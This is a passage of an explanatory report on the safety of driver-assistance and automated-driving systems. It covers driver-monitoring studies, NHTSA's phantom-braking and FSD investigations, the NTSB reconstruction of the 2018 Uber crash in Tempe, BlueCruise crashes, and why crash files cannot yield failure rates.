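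The researchers coded behaviour only during the reminders and for ten seconds on either side, so the study can't show how attentive the drivers were the rest of the time. Neither this study nor MIT's 2019 study is representative of ordinary driving, and they are biased in opposite directions. This study examined moments when a sensor had failed to detect a hand and found many distracted drivers, while MIT's examined moments when Autopilot had disengaged and found alert ones.

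In the owner survey, most people accepted reminders, and more than half of each group called them extremely helpful. But among drivers who had been doing something else when a reminder came, only about a third of the Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist users and 7% of the Super Cruise users said they now did it less often. Nineteen percent of the Autopilot users said they did it more often. A few drivers fooled the sensor, for example by strapping a water bottle to the wheel.

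An eye-tracking camera would identify many of these drivers, but Mueller and colleagues point out that no sensor on the market can detect what a driver is thinking. Some drivers on the Swedish test track hit the obstacle while looking straight at it.

### Whether monitoring prevents crashes

None of these field studies shows whether reminders prevent crashes. Every driver in the Autopilot trial received them, so there was no comparison group, and IIHS concedes that the effect on safety is hard to measure. Breaking up long lapses of attention should help, because they are more dangerous than short ones. But if short lapses become frequent enough, the driver may never look at the road long enough to understand what is happening.

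A 12,000-mile trial is too small to compare how well two kinds of reminder prevent collisions. At Tesla's own unaudited rate of about one major collision per 6 million miles, it would produce an average of 0.002 collisions. Recording 20 collisions, barely enough for a rough comparison, would take about 120 million miles.

Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli describe crash data on the automation itself as mixed. The record is much better for features that step in only to prevent a crash, such as automatic emergency braking. Reagan and colleagues cite repeated findings that cars with such features have significantly fewer or less serious crashes than cars without them. These features work in the background while the driver drives and don't depend on the driver's supervision.

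## Crash investigations and defect complaints

The field studies recorded almost no crashes, so evidence of what happens when supervision fails comes mainly from two US bodies. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, looks for defects that might require a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents, determines their probable causes and recommends changes.

### Phantom braking in 695,000 Teslas

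On 29 June 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of phantom braking that it had opened in February 2022. The closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers braking in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years while Autopilot, Full Self-Driving (FSD) or plain adaptive cruise control was on. Typically, a car travelling at motorway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver saw nothing ahead in the lane. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

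That description covers very different events. Losing 10 mph in three seconds is gentle braking, at about 1.5 metres per second squared, while losing 20 mph in one second is close to an emergency stop. If neither driver reacts, a car following at the same speed makes contact after

t = g/Δv + T/2,

where g is the gap between the cars, Δv is the speed lost and T is the time the car in front takes to lose it. At 70 mph, a driver following one second behind has about four seconds to respond even to the hardest typical braking. A driver following 10 metres behind has 1.6 seconds. It is therefore plausible that nobody crashed, but human drivers deserve some of the credit, since the Tesla drivers accelerated again and those behind them presumably braked.

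Complaints began rising in November 2021, a few months after Tesla switched from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of Tesla's complaint and field data was consistent with this change. Shadows don't return radar echoes, so radar could have contradicted a camera system that mistook a shadow for an obstacle. That would explain the sunny roads, though NHTSA doesn't name a cause.

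Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce unexpected braking. NHTSA had 314 complaints when it opened its investigation and 1,182 when the investigation closed. Yearly reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, with 3 in early 2026. If the yearly figures count the same complaints, about 800 arrived between the opening and the end of 2023, so the updates did not end the complaints quickly. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with publicity, and some drivers may have been reporting older incidents. Some owners may later have stopped reporting incidents or stopped using the system.

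NHTSA's table of reports lists no crashes, injuries or deaths. However, press coverage in 2022 mentioned a report of an injury, and NHTSA doesn't say whether it received that report or why it would have excluded it, so the table doesn't settle whether anyone was hurt. It is more informative about the typical event. NHTSA and Tesla together had about 25,900 reports after NHTSA removed duplicates, and none listed a crash. The rule that gave an upper limit for failure-free driving therefore puts the chance of a crash below about 1 in 8,600 per reported event. This assumes that owners would have reported a crash as phantom braking, but a driver whose car was hit from behind might have blamed the other driver instead.

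NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, but said that closing it did not rule out a safety defect.

Phantom braking in these cars was separate from automatic emergency braking, which is always monitoring and gives audible and visual collision warnings when it intervenes. If a Tesla brakes without a warning, the driver can therefore probably rule out this backup system. She still doesn't know whether the planner is braking for a shadow or for a hazard she has missed, and after several false stops she may not look carefully enough to find out. A driver who cancelled a justified slowdown without ever seeing the hazard would have filed the same complaint as one whose car had braked for nothing.

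### The Tempe crash

Uber also worried about false stops, so it programmed its test cars to wait before braking hard. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90 with a safety driver at the wheel, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data.

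| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, at times unknown object | Nowhere, or along the next lane | Continued |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane | Continued |
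| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Could no longer steer around her, and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her. It was already slowing slightly for a planned right turn, but the planner did not slow for her until the last fifth of a second, if at all. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It then predicted her path from what objects of the new type normally do, which meant travelling along the lane for a vehicle or bicycle and staying still for an unknown object. Even if it had classified her as a pedestrian, it had no default prediction that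 pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk, although it could have predicted her crossing from consistent tracking.

The one-second wait applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the wait, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator had a chance to take over, but the car gave her no alert. After that second, the car would brake if the permitted braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact.

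Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the wait because it was concerned about false alarms. It had some reason to worry about sudden stops, because in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the Uber car. The NTSB doesn't say whether any of these followed needless braking.

Removing the wait would not have been enough to save the woman. When the wait began, the car was about 22 metres from her, judging by the recorded speeds. If the car had started braking then, with the same limit on how quickly braking could increase, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 mph. With the faster limit that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at 20 to 25 mph. The software needed to predict her path sooner. When Uber later simulated the crash, its revised software recognised her 4.5 seconds before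 impact and stopped the car in time.

### A backup that was switched off

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the automation was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

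Those simulations assumed ideal sensors. Volvo's system was also designed to respond to pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when emergency braking would have started. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided a collision or slowed significantly. Engineers could also solve the incompatibility between the two systems. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority, so that both could stay on.

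In the Motional cyclist test, the car also detected a person whom its planner failed to account for, but a backup stopped the car. If the Volvo's emergency braking had been on in Tempe, the car would probably have stopped hard too, without hurting the woman, and engineers could have confirmed the planning fault only from the data. With the backup off, clean stops were better evidence about Uber's planner, because nothing else in the automation could have caused them. But the operator was then the only protection when the planner failed.

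### The operator's phone

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

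The tablet in the car showed only the route and the car's movement. If it had also shown the planner's reasons, an attentive test crew on an earlier drive might have seen that the software kept reclassifying people who were crossing the road. An audible warning would have been more likely to help an operator who was looking at her phone. In Volvo's simulations, the standard collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, 1.5 seconds before the operator looked up.

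The NTSB concluded that the Uber operator's distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency". She was clearly monitoring the car less than an experimental system required, but it is less certain that the car's good performance had made her complacent. She had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times, enough to become used to it. But she put the phone in the console before setting off, and the NTSB based its finding on general research, not on a record of how her attention had changed over those drives. A camera was filming her, but the NTSB found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any of her earlier videos.

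Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 other operators using phones in its videos, even though it checked the videos infrequently. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one, removing someone who might have noticed the pedestrian or the operator's phone use. The NTSB named inadequate oversight and the lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes.

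### Autopilot drivers who did not brake

Private owners had similar crashes. In January 2018, the driver of a Tesla using Autopilot did not respond as the car drove into a stationary fire engine in Culver City, California. NTSB investigators attributed the crash partly to his inattention and overreliance on the automation.

To find out whether this was a wider pattern, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for less than two seconds in eight. In 82% of the 135 crashes with suitable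 data, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

Most of these drivers therefore had time to act. NHTSA concluded that they were not engaged enough in driving, and that Autopilot's warnings had not kept them engaged. The drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's monitoring requirements. But some of those who didn't brake may have been watching the hazard and waiting for the car to deal with it, as drivers did on the Swedish test track. NHTSA also found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected the system to do and what it could do, which is overtrust in Lee and See's sense.

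Autopilot sometimes gave control back too late for the driver to use it. NHTSA reported that in 16 crashes involving emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact on average. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of these crashes but did not prevent them.

Drivers could also switch off part of the automation without realising it. In 55 crashes, the driver appeared to have turned off the automatic steering by moving the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane, and 43 of these crashes came less than five seconds later. These drivers may have thought the car was still steering itself.

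Tesla recalled its cars in December 2023 to improve Autopilot's controls and warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the changes were adequate. One change was a simpler way to switch Autopilot on. NHTSA found that this option was not the default on owners' existing cars, and that drivers could turn it on or off while driving.

### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

FSD relies on cameras, and is supposed to detect when their visibility is poor and warn the driver. In March 2026 NHTSA moved its investigation of this function to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not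 detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla started work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

These cars gave their drivers no sign that anything was wrong, not even unexplained braking. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, raises the possibility that the drivers did not know that FSD's ability to detect hazards had deteriorated, or that they were responsible for intervening.

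In the letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla to recreate what each car's screen would have shown just before and during the crash, and to supply images of the path that FSD had planned. NHTSA could then compare the two to check whether the screen had accurately shown the driver what the car was about to do. Researchers have tested experimental driving models' explanations against the models' planned paths, but NHTSA would be checking a product that people drive every day, in cases where it failed.

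NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports that the investigation began with 58 reports, 14 crashes and 23 injuries among 2.88 million cars. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. A driver who has come to expect the car to stop at red lights has very little time to notice that it isn't stopping.

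It may be unclear at first whether driver assistance was active in a crash, as two more recent cases show. In June 2026 a Tesla struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The car was "reportedly" using driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). In October a Tesla entered a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed that it was active.

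There is less official evidence about supervised robotaxis. In October 2026 NHTSA began considering a petition that claims Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The regulator estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). According to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*, the petition cites three videos from social media and mentions no crashes, and NHTSA has yet to decide whether to open an investigation. Even if the claims are true, they don't show whether safety drivers step in when they should.

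### BlueCruise and drivers who seemed to be watching

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary car on a motorway at night. Moments earlier, the vehicle ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stationary car, much as the lead car did on the Swedish test track. The investigators found no record of braking or steering by the driver or the Ford before impact.

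In San Antonio, the Ford was travelling at about 75 mph and its driver was distracted by the infotainment system. In Philadelphia, the driver was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, had been drinking, and was probably using her phone. The NTSB found overreliance on the automation in both cases. San Antonio is the better evidence of overreliance, because alcohol and speeding could account for much of what happened in Philadelphia. But drivers without automation also get distracted by screens, and we can't tell from a single crash whether the San Antonio driver would have watched the road more closely when driving manually.

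According to the NTSB, the cars' emergency braking probably could not have handled either situation, because the vehicles ahead were stationary, it was dark and the Fords were travelling at motorway speed. A car at 75 mph needs about 70 metres to stop even when it brakes hard. The drivers were using hands-free automation at speeds where they could not count on emergency braking if their attention lapsed.

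Ford's system monitored drivers with a camera, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer for its distraction alert, so a driver could look away repeatedly without getting a warning. The system also could not tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB called for performance standards for driver monitoring and for changes to BlueCruise. NHTSA's defects office has opened its own investigation, according to WardsAuto.

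### Why crash files cannot give a failure rate

A detailed crash record, like the one from Tempe, can show which parts of the system failed and in what order. To calculate how often such failures happen, investigators would also need a complete count of crashes and the distance driven with the automation on.

The count of Autopilot crashes is far from complete. Tesla receives automatic data mostly from crashes that set off airbags or similar protection, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. If Autopilot crashes are similar, a rate based on airbag deployments would leave out about four in five of them. Comparing makers is also difficult, since most others rely mainly on customers to report crashes. Tesla may therefore appear to have more crashes partly because it detects more of them.

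The same problem affects newer systems. The NTSB found that Ford's data collection did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, and that NHTSA's crash data is "likely not comprehensive". In June 2026, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published a letter to NHTSA arguing, based on a Reuters investigation, that Tesla has used misleading and incomplete statistics to promote FSD.

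Even a complete count of crashes would leave out the stops in which a backup system made up for a faulty planner. In the illustrative calculation, a car whose planner ignores cyclists still makes 990 clean stops in every 1,000 at low speed, because its backup works. Investigators might examine the other ten. The planner fails in the same way in the 990 clean stops, but those would normally produce neither a crash report nor a complaint.
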